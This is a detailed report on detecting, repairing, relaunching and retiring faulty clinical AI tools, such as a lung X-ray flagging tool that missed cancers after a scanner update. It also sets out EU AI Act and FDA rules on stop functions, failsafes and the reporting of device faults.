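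This search can't find the 14 cancers that the tool would have missed anyway. To look for them, radiologists would have to re-read all 14,000 films, which would take about 467 hours at two minutes a film, compared with 14 hours for the 420. The group can reasonably decide against this, since the fault did not cause those misses and the radiologists would have to neglect new patients. Re-reading a random sample of 500 films would not help much, because it would probably contain at most one of these cancers. A precaution that takes less work is to compare the list of 14,000 names with new cancer diagnoses every few months for a year or two.

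In the look-back, the corrected version only picks out films for a radiologist to judge, so the group can use it well before it is fit to return to daily work. If the manufacturer needs months to produce a correction, the radiologists should start reviewing films without it, perhaps beginning with those of smokers and older patients.

### Correcting the record and telling patients

Staff should add a dated correction to the patient's record and leave the original result visible. Later doctors and courts need to know what the first doctor saw to understand the decision. For patients who had changed practice, the health service's information centre likewise gave the new practice both the old and the new QRISK2 score.

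The 40 patients who need a scan will learn about the error, but the 20 already in follow-up are easier to forget. Some of them may have started treatment weeks late because of the missing flag. They and the families of any patients who have died deserve to know that, even if nothing more can be done. For the 360 patients whose new flags the radiologist dismissed, a personal letter would probably worry them more than it would help them, and a public notice with a phone number seems enough. NHS England's test of clinical significance supports this approach, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of the organisation that made the mistake, so someone outside the radiology department should make the decision.

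Many patients won't know that software helped read their X-ray. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends telling patients in plain language when AI contributes to decisions about their care, and suggests that hospitals consider giving them a right to have a human review those decisions. Hospitals that have already done this will find it much easier to talk to patients about an error.

### Matching the repair to the cause

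Engineers can choose a repair only after they know what went wrong.

| Cause | Repair | In the X-ray example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, missing or altered inputs | Correct the data feed | Reverse the scanner update, or convert new images to look like the old ones |
| Scores have shifted but still rank patients well | Change the alert threshold | Flag images at a lower score |
| Stated risks are too high or too low | Recalibrate the scores | Adjust the scores until a stated risk of 20% means 20% again |
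| The relationship between inputs and disease has changed | Retrain the model | Train it on images from the updated scanners |
| The tool fails only for some patients or equipment | Narrow the permitted use | Exclude the updated scanners |
| A new version of the tool introduced the fault | Roll back | No benefit |
| The training data were wrong or unlawful to use | Correct the data and retrain, or remove their influence | Does not apply |

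Changing a threshold is quick but fixes only certain faults. Suppose the X-ray tool scores each image from 0 to 100 and flags those at 50 or above. If the scanner update lowers every score by 8 points, a new threshold of 42 restores exactly the old flags. But if the update blurs only small growths, the scores for small cancers drop into the range of healthy lungs. A lower threshold would then catch those cancers only by flagging many healthy people as well.

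Recalibration adjusts a model's predicted probabilities. For example, if a sepsis model gives a group of patients a 20% risk but only 10% of them develop sepsis, the predicted odds are 1 to 4 and the actual odds are 1 to 9. Engineers can correct this by multiplying all the model's odds by four-ninths, which lowers a predicted risk of 50% to about 31%. Recalibration keeps the patients in the same order, so it can't repair a model that ranks sick patients below healthy ones.

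*High Time for Pathology AI* advises laboratories to investigate the root cause before they consider retraining, which is the repair people tend to think of first. If the cause is a broken data feed, retraining teaches the model to expect broken data, and it will fail again when somebody fixes the feed. For example, retraining QRISK2 to compensate for missing diagnoses would have been the wrong repair.

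The data from the incident may also be unsuitable for training, partly because the second hospital group has images of only about 70 cancers from its updated scanners. Worse, if both the tool and the radiologist missed a cancer, the film is still recorded as normal. A model trained on those records would learn to miss the same kind of cancer. The look-back removes some of these false labels, so it should come before any retraining.

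Finally, staff have to test a retrained model again on everything, because it may improve on images from the updated scanners and get worse on others. If they correct the feed instead, they can keep a model whose behaviour they already know.

Narrowing a tool's permitted use is an underrated option because it requires no new model and patients outside the problem group keep the benefit. But it depends on software to enforce the limit, since a busy radiographer can't be expected to remember which scanner the tool no longer covers.

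### Removing the influence of bad data

A trained model retains what it learned from a patient's record even after the record is deleted from the database. Machine unlearning is a set of methods for changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI* (Porter, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2026) argues that high-risk clinical tools should be built with some capacity for unlearning. Many of its reasons concern rights, such as a patient withdrawing consent or an Indigenous community withdrawing approval for the use of its data. Others concern safety, since a sepsis model may have learned from outcome labels later found to be wrong, a deterioration model from corrupted sensor readings, or any model from data that an attacker had tampered with.

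The most reliable way to remove the influence of bad data is to delete the data and retrain the model from scratch, which can take days or weeks for a large model. Approximate methods estimate how much the unwanted records contributed and adjust the model to cancel their effect, often within hours, but some influence may remain. A third method, which developers must plan before training, is to divide the data into, say, ten parts and train a separate component on each. The tool then combines the components' answers. To remove one patient's data, developers retrain only the component that used it. If a faulty scanner's images are spread over all ten parts, however, they have to retrain everything, so it helps to keep each hospital's data together. Certified methods come with a mathematical guarantee about how much influence remains, but they work mainly for simpler models.

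Unlearning can remove too much or too little. Porter and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer model that forgets one group's melanomas and then performs worse on other patients with similar skin. They also describe an experiment with software that outlines the prostate on scans, in which simple further training left much of the model's performance on the "forgotten" data intact, while full retraining reduced it substantially. When the vendor runs the model, the hospital has to rely on the vendor's evidence that the unlearning worked.

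Working examples of unlearning are scarce. The clearest reported ones are commercial image generators that had to unlearn an artist's style, and research projects in medical imaging. For a safety fault in a hospital today, retraining on corrected data is usually the better choice where it is affordable, because unlearning removes the error without teaching the model the correct pattern. The case for unlearning is stronger when the data were accurate but the developer has lost the right to use them. Some tools avoid much of the problem by looking up patient records when they answer a question instead of learning from them in training. Staff can then delete a record, although copies may remain in logs.

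### Conditions for return

The Health Sector Coordinating Council sets five conditions for putting a tool back into use. Staff must have found and fixed the root cause. They must have retested the model against its original benchmarks and against data that represent the incident period. Clinicians must have assessed whether any patients need follow-up. The hospital should also reassess the tool's risk and record the lessons. The patient assessment is a good requirement because without it a hospital could repair the tool and overlook patients it may have harmed.

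In the second condition, the test on the original benchmark shows whether the repair has damaged anything that used to work. That benchmark would not have revealed the X-ray fault, because its images came from scanners without the update, so the test on the incident data is needed to show that the tool now works on images from updated scanners.

When the disease is rare, these tests are less conclusive than they seem. Suppose the repaired tool flags 56 of the 70 cancers from the 14 weeks, which is exactly 80%. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 88%, a range that barely excludes the faulty tool's 65%. Subgroup results are even less certain. If 20 of the cancers were in women and the tool flags 16 of them, the plausible range is about 58% to 92%, so the tool could still be performing badly for women. A hospital group can't solve this alone,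 but it can ask the manufacturer to pool cases from every customer with the same scanners. It should use a subgroup result based on 20 patients only to check for very large failures.

The next step is a silent trial on new patients, with the output hidden from clinicians. Research regulators make the same distinction between gathering evidence without affecting patients and running studies that change their care, as Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026) describe in *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*. In four weeks the second hospital group would take 4,000 X-rays. A working tool would flag about 400 and the faulty one about 300, a difference too large to be chance. But only about 20 of the X-rays would show cancers. A working tool would flag 16 of these and the faulty one 13, and chance could easily produce that difference. The silent trial is therefore a good way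 to test the data feed, but it can't measure sensitivity well.

*High Time for Pathology AI* points out that a silent trial also cannot show how radiologists will behave when the flags return. They may ignore the tool because it failed before, or rely on it too much because someone told them it is fixed. The group could bring the flags back in one hospital first and compare radiologists' decisions there with those at the other hospitals.

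*High Time for Pathology AI* calls for a named clinical owner and a named technical owner to approve a launch, and a relaunch should require the same approval. In the council's scheme, the AI programme lead and the hospital's top lawyer are accountable for retesting the model, and clinical leaders are only consulted. That seems wrong for a tool that affects diagnosis, because a clinician should be able to refuse the relaunch.

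The council's conditions should also require the second hospital group to start counting flags before it turns them back on. The group took 14 weeks to notice the fault, and with the same monitoring, the next one could last as long.

### When the repair needs the FDA

In the US, a manufacturer that changes a device may need new permission before it can sell the changed version. Most of the relevant rules concern the 510(k), a submission showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) distinguishes two kinds of repair. If the change only returns the software to the specification the agency last cleared, the manufacturer probably doesn't need a new 510(k), though it still has to test the change and keep records. The manufacturer probably does need one if it makes the change to reduce a known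 risk or respond to injuries, and intends the change to significantly affect safety. The same reasoning applies to repairs made as part of a recall.

The distinction can be hard to apply to AI, because a single repair may fit both descriptions. For example, adding a step to convert the new X-ray images responds to a known risk and also restores the old sensitivity. If the cleared specification covered the updated scanners, the manufacturer could argue that it was only restoring the tool. If it didn't, the repair would add the ability to work with new equipment, and the manufacturer would have to assess whether that could significantly affect safety or performance.

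A predetermined change control plan can avoid the delay by letting a manufacturer get permission for specified changes in advance, as part of the original submission. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) lists three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol with pass marks for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The 2025 version keeps this structure. The manufacturer can release a change covered by the plan without another submission if it follows the protocol.

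Suppose the X-ray tool's plan allows retraining for new scanner software, provided that sensitivity on a fixed test set is at least 78%. A retrained model that reaches 80% can go out to hospitals once the manufacturer has completed the protocol. If the model reaches only 76%, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan or lower the pass mark, even though 76% is much better than the faulty tool's 65%. The FDA calls it a deviation when a manufacturer doesn't or can't follow the plan. Releasing a significant change outside the plan would probably require a new submission first, and selling the device without one could lead to seizure or a court order. A repair that the plan never mentioned, such as switching to a different kind of model, falls under the ordinary rules.

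These plans suit faults that a manufacturer can foresee, such as those caused by changing scanners or aging patients. It can hardly write a protocol for a fault it hasn't imagined. The plans also permit changes without requiring them. The FDA does not count it as a deviation if a manufacturer chooses not to make a planned change, so a hospital that wants a guaranteed repair has to put it in the contract.

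Eto and colleagues warn that hospitals that build their own tools may effectively become the legal manufacturers. Such a hospital should get legal advice before its data scientists retrain a tool.

### Permanent retirement

Sometimes no repair is good enough. The retested tool may keep failing, the vendor may have stopped supporting it, or the fallback may have worked so well that nobody wants the tool back. Porter and colleagues add the case of a developer that can't show it has removed the influence of data it had no right to use, where destroying the model may be the only defensible remedy.

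*Decommission*, part of an Australian government standard for AI, distinguishes retiring a system from retiring a model, which is only one of the system's components. The X-ray tool also has a connection to the image archive, a notice on the radiologists' screens, a place in the reading queue and probably an account with access to patient records. If technicians delete the model but leave the account, an attacker could use it while nobody is monitoring it.

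The Health Sector Coordinating Council divides retiring a tool into three parts. Clinical and IT staff first plan how the department will work without the tool, including any replacement. Unaided reading was a temporary fallback for the X-ray group, and it now needs permanent staffing. Next, technicians extract the hospital's data, check that the copies are complete, and archive the model with its records. Last, they destroy the data that nobody should keep, close the software's accounts, and update the hospital's list of AI systems. The vendor has to destroy its copies too. The council wants contracts to require this and to give hospitals the right to export their data and get help with the transition, because a hospital has little leverage over a vendor it is leaving.

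The need to archive a retired tool can conflict with the need to destroy it. If another fault comes to light two years later, the hospital will need the old model and its logs to find the affected patients. For most tools, the best answer is to keep a locked copy that can't connect to any clinical system, at least until the look-back and any legal claims are over. This may not be possible if the tool was retired because patients withdrew their data, since the archived model still contains what it learned from them. The hospital may then have to complete its look-back before deleting the model, so it needs to start the look-back on the day it decides to retire the tool.

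## The view that the law should require a failsafe in the device

People who want the law to require a failsafe argue that manufacturers should build in a safe way to stop a device before it goes on sale. A hospital can set thresholds, train its staff and rehearse its fallback, and still have no safe way to stop a tool. If an X-ray tool can show only a flag or no flag, switching it off leaves every image unflagged, so they all look normal. If an insulin controller has no preset rate to return to, a patient who switches it off may get no insulin.

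Supporters of a legal requirement argue mainly that a manufacturer gains very little from adding a failsafe. Buyers compare accuracy and price, and few of them can see how a product behaves when it fails. The Health Sector Coordinating Council tells hospitals to ask vendors whether they can safely disable a product, but asking helps only if the buyer can go elsewhere. A large hospital group may be able to insist on a failsafe, but a rural practice often has to accept the vendor's standard terms, and a person with an insulin pump at home has no IT department. If failsafes depend on goodwill and bargaining, they will tend to be missing for the people who would cope worst without them.

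A failsafe also takes much less work to design in than to add later. Suppose the X-ray tool's designers give each image one of three results: flagged, not flagged or not analysed. The third result takes a little extra code and testing. If they leave it out and a hospital asks for it two years later, they have to change the tool, the makers of the image archive and the viewing software have to display the new result, and everyone has to retest the connections. In the US the manufacturer may also need a new 510(k), because it is making the change to reduce a known risk.

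For some devices, only the manufacturer can build the failsafe. A hospital can stop sending images to the X-ray tool, but it can't build a preset fallback dose into a pump it didn't make.

This is a sensible argument about incentives, but the documented shutdowns give it little support. Michigan turned off its sepsis alerts though no law required an off switch, and TPP was able to disable the QRISK2 calculator once the regulator told it to. The calculator stayed on too long because people were slow to act, and a mandatory failsafe might not have changed that.

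### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, which comes closest to turning this view into law, imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if device law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Most AI medical devices meet this test. Some simple ones that manufacturers may certify themselves do not, and neither does most software outside device law.

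The Act's most important rules for a shutdown are in *Article 14*, *Article 15*, *Article 20*, *Article 26* and *Article 79*, each of which the European Commission publishes on its own page.

Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Both abilities matter for the X-ray tool, because a radiologist can disregard a wrong flag, but overruling single results does nothing about the cancers the tool misses.

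Manufacturers have to provide these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". They can build a safeguard into the product or name a measure for the hospital to carry out, so a manufacturer could arguably comply by printing instructions for disconnecting the tool. The article doesn't define a safe state or specify how quickly the system must halt, whether the stop applies to one patient or the whole hospital, or what users should see afterwards. Technical standards may fill these gaps, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) found that the standards for testing human oversight were still in development.

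Article 15 is weaker still on failsafes because it makes them one option among several. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and manufacturers may achieve this through redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal difficulties and shortcomings in the article.

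Other parts of Article 15 may be more useful in a shutdown. The manufacturer has to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions, and the system has to perform consistently throughout its life. If the manufacturer declared a sensitivity of 80% for the X-ray tool, a fall to 65% is evidence that the tool no longer complies with the Act.

Such evidence matters because, under Article 20, a manufacturer with reason to think that its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate", and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. Harm to a patient doesn't trigger this duty on its own. Another paragraph of the article requires a manufacturer that learns its system endangers people to investigate at once and tell the authorities, but it doesn't itself require the manufacturer to stop the system.

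The article also lets the manufacturer choose the remedy and doesn't require it to warn clinicians before disabling a tool. If the X-ray tool's manufacturer disabled it remotely at 3 a.m. and emailed the hospital at 9 a.m., radiologists could spend six hours assuming that the absence of flags meant the tool had found no problems.

The hospital's duty is stricter. As the deployer, it must suspend use under Article 26 if it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, and it must tell the manufacturer or distributor and the authority without undue delay. EU product law defines such a risk as one that goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose, but sets no numerical threshold. Article 26 makes no exception for a hospital whose fallback is more dangerous than the faulty tool. It also doesn't specify whether hiding the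 output, or limiting the tool to unaffected scanners, counts as suspension, and it sets no conditions for turning the tool back on.

Deployers must normally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Six months of logs would have covered the 14 weeks in which the second X-ray group missed its fault, but some of the QRISK2 errors went back about seven years. Hospitals that expect to do a look-back should keep logs for much longer than the minimum.

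Article 26 also does little for people who use a device at home. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so a patient with an insulin controller has no duty to monitor or suspend it. These patients depend most on the safeguards the manufacturer has built in.

Under Article 79, if a national authority has good reason to think a system presents a risk, it evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. If the system doesn't comply, the authority must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to act, the authority can restrict or ban the system.

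Fifteen working days is three weeks. In that time, the first X-ray group would take 6,000 images and confirm about 15 lung cancers, of which the faulty tool would flag about ten instead of twelve. That delay may be tolerable for a tool that advises radiologists, but it is far too long for a device that gives overdoses. The article also sets no deadline for the evaluation that comes first.

Article 82 covers systems that are dangerous even though they comply with the Act. For medical devices, Article 74 substitutes the procedures of device law where these offer equivalent protection, so a hospital may deal with the device regulator as usual.

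### The Digital Omnibus

None of these duties on manufacturers and hospitals applies to medical devices yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed many of the Act's rules. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moves the start date for high-risk medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The legislators' reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

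The postponement covers Articles 14, 15, 20 and 26 but not Article 79. An authority can therefore already open an evaluation of a dangerous AI system, but until 2028 it can't fault a medical device under the Act for having no stop function.

Medical devices stayed under the high-risk rules only after a dispute. Industry associations had asked for the AI requirements to be applied through device law alone, to avoid parallel duties, and Taylor Wessing reports that Parliament had proposed a version of this. The final compromise did this for machinery but not for medical devices.

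Hospitals might have lost the AI Act's duty to suspend a dangerous device if legislators had moved medical devices in the same way as machinery. The Official Journal text requires the Commission to write the relevant AI requirements into machinery law by August 2028. These include the substance of Articles 14 and 15, so the stop function should survive. They don't include Article 26, so a factory will not have the Act's duty to suspend a dangerous machine.

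The Commission could still weaken the stop-function requirement before it takes effect. By 2 August 2027 it must specify where device law already gives equal or better protection, and it can then limit the matching requirements of the AI Act. This power covers Articles 14, 15 and 20, but not Articles 26 or 79. The Commission must not reduce the overall level of protection, but much depends on how it judges equivalence. If it accepted a general duty to control risk as equivalent to a stop function, hospitals would still have to suspend dangerous tools, but no one would have been specifically required to make those tools easy to stop.

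According to Taylor Wessing, the Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise the device rules would make them the primary framework for medical devices, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent.

The Act also leaves a gap for older products. If a manufacturer lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the cut-off date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This makes sense for manufacturers, who would otherwise have to redesign products already in use, but hospitals could be buying tools without a required stop function well after 2028. The exemption could also discourage repairs, since a manufacturer that wants to retrain an old X-ray tool on new scanner images may hesitate if the change would bring the whole product under the Act.

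### US rules for devices that control treatment

The closest US precedent is FDA guidance on devices that measure something in the body and adjust treatment automatically. *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers ventilators that adjust oxygen, machines that adjust anaesthesia and pumps that control blood pressure, among others. Because it is guidance, manufacturers may satisfy the law in another way, but it is far more specific than the AI Act about how a device should fail.

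Suppose a pump in intensive care delivers noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, and adjusts the dose to keep the patient's pressure near a target. The pressure sensor comes loose and reads almost zero. A badly designed controller would keep raising the dose. Stopping the pump could be just as bad, because the drug wears off within minutes and the patient's blood pressure could collapse.

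The FDA's recommendations deal with this situation at several points:

- **Entrance criteria.** The pump does not begin automatic control until it has enough information about the patient, including a reliable pressure reading.
- **Limits on delivered therapy.** The designers cap the dose, the total amount over time and the speed at which the dose can change.
- **Fallback mode.** When the pump detects the loose sensor, it alerts the nurse and continues at a preset dose.
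- **Exit criteria.** The pump shows why automatic control ended, how much drug the patient has received and what the vital signs have been.

If the nurse later restarts automatic control, the pump should first ask what treatment the patient received in the meantime.

The limits may be the most valuable of these because they work even if nobody has noticed the fault. Say the pump is giving 8 micrograms a minute when the sensor comes loose, and the designers have set a ceiling of 15 and a maximum rise of 1 microgram a minute. The dose will then take at least seven minutes to reach the ceiling and can't go beyond it. The slow rise gives the device or the nurse time to catch the problem, and the ceiling limits the harm if they don't. The same ceiling works whether a simple formula or a neural network chooses the dose, which is helpful because the guidance makes no specific recommendations about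 machine learning, which manufacturers are asked to discuss with the agency.

The FDA also wants manufacturers to consider how long users take to respond, and to test whether users can do what the fallback requires. A fallback that needs a nurse within 30 seconds is not much use on a ward where a nurse usually takes three minutes to arrive.

One hazard in the guidance is that a device that keeps a measurement steady can hide the fact that the patient is getting worse. This makes a simple stop button look riskier. If the patient in the example is bleeding, the pump may hold the blood pressure at its target by steadily raising the dose, so the usual alarm never sounds. If someone then stops the pump, the nurse takes over a much sicker patient than they would expect from the monitor. The pump therefore needs to show the dose as well as the blood pressure, and to sound an alarm about the dose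 if necessary.

The FDA took its definition of a fallback mode from an existing international engineering standard for closed-loop devices. This weakens the claim that industry would neglect failsafes without a law, although it doesn't show how many manufacturers follow the standard.

For automated insulin controllers, the FDA has made some of these ideas binding through special controls, conditions that a particular type of device must meet. A controller that doesn't meet them falls into the strictest device class, which requires a more demanding approval. Therapy must stay safe both while a connection is lost and when it returns. Tests must cover problems that occur during the interruption, such as a blockage in the pump. The controller must continue to operate safely if it receives data outside the expected range, and the manufacturer must show that it has controlled every hazard in the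 final design.

The FDA's rule requires treatment to continue safely and doesn't mention a stop button, whereas the AI Act refers to a halt. The FDA's wording is better for insulin. A sensible reader of the Act would accept that a pump is in a "safe state" if it has stopped its algorithm but still delivers background insulin, though the text would be clearer if it described that possibility.

The FDA's rule also leaves room for different designs. The agency classified the first such controller, Tandem's Control-IQ, in 2019, about five months after the company applied. In 2022 it cleared the Omnipod 5, which uses different glucose targets and runs partly on a phone. According to the FDA summary republished by Innolitics, a consultancy, the Omnipod 5 leaves its limited mode and returns to full automation when it receives a valid glucose reading. If the user turns the controller off, the pump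 follows a background insulin program set by the user or a clinician.

In some devices, stopping is a form of treatment. FDA's *Product Classification* includes a type of controller that suspends and resumes insulin at specified thresholds. Its manufacturer has to define exactly when to stop and restart, details that Article 26 of the AI Act leaves out.

### Why a safe state is harder to define for advice

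A pump is a relatively easy case. The Omnipod 5 recalculates the dose every five minutes and can detect when glucose readings stop arriving. It can also fall back on a dose that a clinician or the patient has already chosen. The X-ray tool gets no feedback until a doctor confirms a diagnosis, often weeks later. It has no previous treatment to return to, and no output is automatically harmless, because the effect depends on how a radiologist interprets it.

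If the X-ray tool shows no flags after a fault, radiologists may take the images for normal. If it flags everything, no cancer goes unflagged, but the first hospital group would get 2,000 flags a week instead of 200, and its radiologists would soon ignore them. The best choice is to mark every image "not analysed", but this is safe only if the group has enough radiologists to read the images unaided and another way to decide which ones they read first.

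So a safe state for advice is partly a property of the hospital, and no manufacturer can supply all of it.

| Tool | If it simply stops | A reasonable safe state | The hospital's or user's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin controller | The patient may get no insulin | The pump delivers a preset background rate and alerts the user | Keep the preset rate current |
| X-ray flags | Unflagged images look normal | The software marks every image "not analysed" | Provide enough radiologists and reorder the queue |
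| Sepsis alerts | Silence looks like good news | Ward screens show that the alerts are off | Have nurses check patients at fixed intervals |
| Note-drafting tool | Clinicians get no draft | The software leaves the note blank and marks unsigned drafts for checking | Allow time to write notes by hand |
| Agent changing a prescription | The patient may have both drugs or neither | The software completes or reverses linked steps together | Have a clinician review each unfinished order |

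Stopping the system and doing nothing else is almost enough for the note-drafting tool, but it could kill a patient who depends on the insulin controller. The FDA similarly warns that a safeguard for closed-loop devices may suit one group of patients or one setting but not another.

A law could still require the manufacturer to do its part. The customer should be able to disable an advisory tool without the vendor's help, and the software should mark a missing result as missing. The instructions should explain what the hospital needs to have ready before it switches the tool off. Article 14 already allows this division of work, because it accepts measures that the manufacturer identifies and the hospital carries out. Any workable rule for advisory tools needs such a clause, even though it looks like a loophole if a manufacturer uses it to avoid building an off switch.

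### Knowing when to press the button

One objection is that a stop button doesn't help if nobody knows when to press it. The second X-ray group could have turned its tool off at any time during the 14 weeks, but nobody had noticed the fault.

This would be a decisive objection to a law that required only a button. But Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing a system be able to monitor it and detect anomalies, and a law could be more specific about how. For example, it could require the X-ray tool to display the share of images it flags each week beside the normal 10%. In the second group, the tool would have flagged about 75 images a week instead of 100, and somebody would probably have asked questions within a week or two. This would cost the manufacturer very little. It would not catch every fault, and it is harder to say whether monitoring can catch most of them in time.

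Some supporters may want to go further and have the device stop itself, as an insulin controller ends full automation when it loses its sensor. This works well when the device can detect the fault with near certainty. The X-ray tool can't do this, because the share of X-rays it flags might fall just because a flu outbreak has brought in many younger patients whose lungs are healthy apart from the infection. An automatic stop would then take the tool away when radiologists were busiest. For devices that give advice, it seems better to require an automatic warning and leave the decision to a person. For devices that control a drug, hard limits on the dose are almost always worth requiring.

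### One mechanism for many designs

A second objection is that a mechanism written into law may suit one design and harm another. The Omnipod 5's 20-minute limit on missing sensor readings and the closed-loop trial's 30-minute limit both seem reasonable. A law that fixed the limit at 20 minutes could have excluded the trial's pump without any evidence that patients would be safer. A broader rule requiring every device to halt when it detected a fault could be much worse, because a ventilator might stop supporting a patient's breathing after a minor sensor error.

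This is a strong argument against prescribing the mechanism, but it doesn't apply to a law that prescribes the outcome. The law could require the manufacturer to name the safe state for each foreseeable fault, explain why that state suits the intended patients, test it with real users and describe it in the instructions. The FDA's rule for insulin controllers works roughly like this. It sets the aim and repeatedly requires measures that are "appropriate, as determined by FDA".

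An outcome rule depends heavily on who judges the manufacturer's solution. In the US, the FDA judges it for insulin controllers. In the EU, the outside body that assesses a medical device before sale will normally also check it against the AI Act's requirements. The Official Journal text lets existing device assessors begin this work under certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Assessors with little AI experience may accept a stop button that works in a demonstration without asking what the radiologist will see after someone presses it.

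## The view that ordinary medical device law is enough

Supporters of this view agree that somebody must be able to stop an unsafe device, but they object to a second set of rules for devices that contain AI. Device law already makes manufacturers plan for faults, correct them and report serious ones, so they think separate AI rules add cost and delay without making patients safer.

In Europe the main supporters are trade associations. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) gives device manufacturers' case. It calls the EU's two device regulations, one of which covers laboratory tests, rigorous and suited to their purpose. It says that adding the AI Act's duties "does not raise the bar" and could delay patients' access to new products. MedTech Europe wants lawmakers to write any AI requirements into the device regulations, so that manufacturers face one set of rules and one assessment.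 It does not object to stop buttons or human oversight.

*AI omnibus* (2026), by the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, estimates that a typical small manufacturer would save up to €600,000 in its first year if it no longer had to comply with both the AI Act and its own sector's safety law. That figure is an upper limit for manufacturing in general, and it draws on a report by an AI industry association and a venture capital firm's institute. Calling the burden "double" also overstates it slightly, because the same outside body can normally check a device against both laws. However, a small company may still have to show twice, in different terms, that it has controlled the same risk.

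In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, written for the Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, Coleman and Pencina (2025) argue that the FDA's review before sale is necessary but not sufficient for AI, because some faults appear only later. They want to build on existing safety reporting and add monitoring only for devices that could seriously harm patients and may give different outputs for the same input. Some of these devices would undergo their original tests again at lengthening intervals. For others, hospitals' record systems would collect errors and near misses. Hospitals with the same device would pool their results in a shared registry, which would alert the manufacturer and the FDA to problems.

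Participation would be voluntary, but Coleman and Pencina expect manufacturers to join, partly because they fear lawsuits. US courts often protect a manufacturer that disclosed a device's risks to the doctor who chose it, but Coleman and Pencina think this defence fails when the doctor can't tell how the AI reached its answer.

Coleman and Pencina's plan might not have helped the X-ray groups much. The X-ray tool always gives the same answer for the same image, so it may not count as unpredictable enough for extra monitoring. Repeating the original tests would not reveal the fault either, because the test images predate the scanner update. For this fault, the useful parts of the plan are that they allow for tests on a hospital's own data and want hospitals to look for errors that follow an update to connected systems.

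### The proposal to revise EU device law

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to both device regulations that would give the trade associations most of what they want. The proposal would move medical devices into the part of the AI Act where products follow their own sector's law, as the Digital Omnibus has since done with machinery. Once the Commission had written AI requirements into device law, manufacturers would meet them mainly through that law.

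The proposed revision is not yet law. MedTech Europe called it "the critical vehicle" for its concerns after legislators left medical devices out of the Omnibus exemption in May 2026, and in June described it as still under way (MedTech Europe, 2026). Until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text, AI devices are still due to fall under both sets of rules from August 2028.

As with machinery, the stop function could be easier to keep under device law alone than the hospital's duty to suspend a dangerous tool. The device regulations mostly bind manufacturers, importers and distributors, and leave hospitals to national law. For a single set of rules to protect patients as well as the present two would, lawmakers need to add a duty for hospitals or rely on each country to have one. The associations' statements do not cover this.

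### How device law deals with a fault

Manufacturers usually manage risk by following ISO 14971, an international standard that regulators in the EU and the US recognise. For the X-ray tool, the manufacturer would list what could go wrong, including a scanner update that changes the images. It would then trace how this could hurt someone, for example if the tool doesn't flag a cancer, the radiologist overlooks it, and treatment starts late. It would estimate how likely and how severe that harm is, and compare the result with limits set in advance. If the risk is too high, the manufacturer should first try to make the design safer, then add protective measures, and rely on warnings only for what remains. After launch, the manufacturer has to keep collecting information and revising its estimates.

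This process can lead to a failsafe even if no law mentions one. X-ray files normally record the scanner's software version, so the tool could have checked the version and marked an image "not analysed" if nobody had tested the tool on images from that version. Radiologists would then have known on the first day that they were reading without its help. This safeguard is cheap, and a conscientious manufacturer might well have found it by following the standard.

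A less conscientious manufacturer could have decided that scanner updates were unlikely to matter, or that a line in the instructions was enough. ISO 14971 lets manufacturers set their own limits on acceptable risk, although regulators and outside assessors can challenge them. EU device law is somewhat stricter. It requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, in the same order of preference, and to limit the consequences of a single fault in software. But it is debatable whether a changed image from a working scanner counts as a fault in the tool.

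Once a device is on the market, the law relies on reports with deadlines.

| What has happened | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The device may have contributed to a death or serious injury | The manufacturer reports within 30 days, or 5 working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public | The manufacturer reports within 15 days, 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, or 2 days for a serious threat to public health |
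| The manufacturer corrects or removes the device to reduce a health risk | It reports within 10 working days of starting | It reports before starting, unless the matter is too urgent |
| The manufacturer does not act | The FDA can order a halt and then a recall | The national authority sets a deadline and can then restrict or withdraw the device |

US hospitals, too, must report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days, and a serious injury at least to the manufacturer.

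In the EU, a correction or removal of this kind is called a "field safety corrective action", and the manufacturer explains it to users in a field safety notice. The manufacturer must tell the authority without undue delay, but the law sets no fixed deadline for finishing the repair. In the US, the time limit for reporting a correction starts only when the manufacturer begins the correction, so a manufacturer that spends three months deciding whether complaints about the X-ray tool are justified can still report on time. Chen, Teng and colleagues, in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, report the criticism that US recalls often take a long time to begin.

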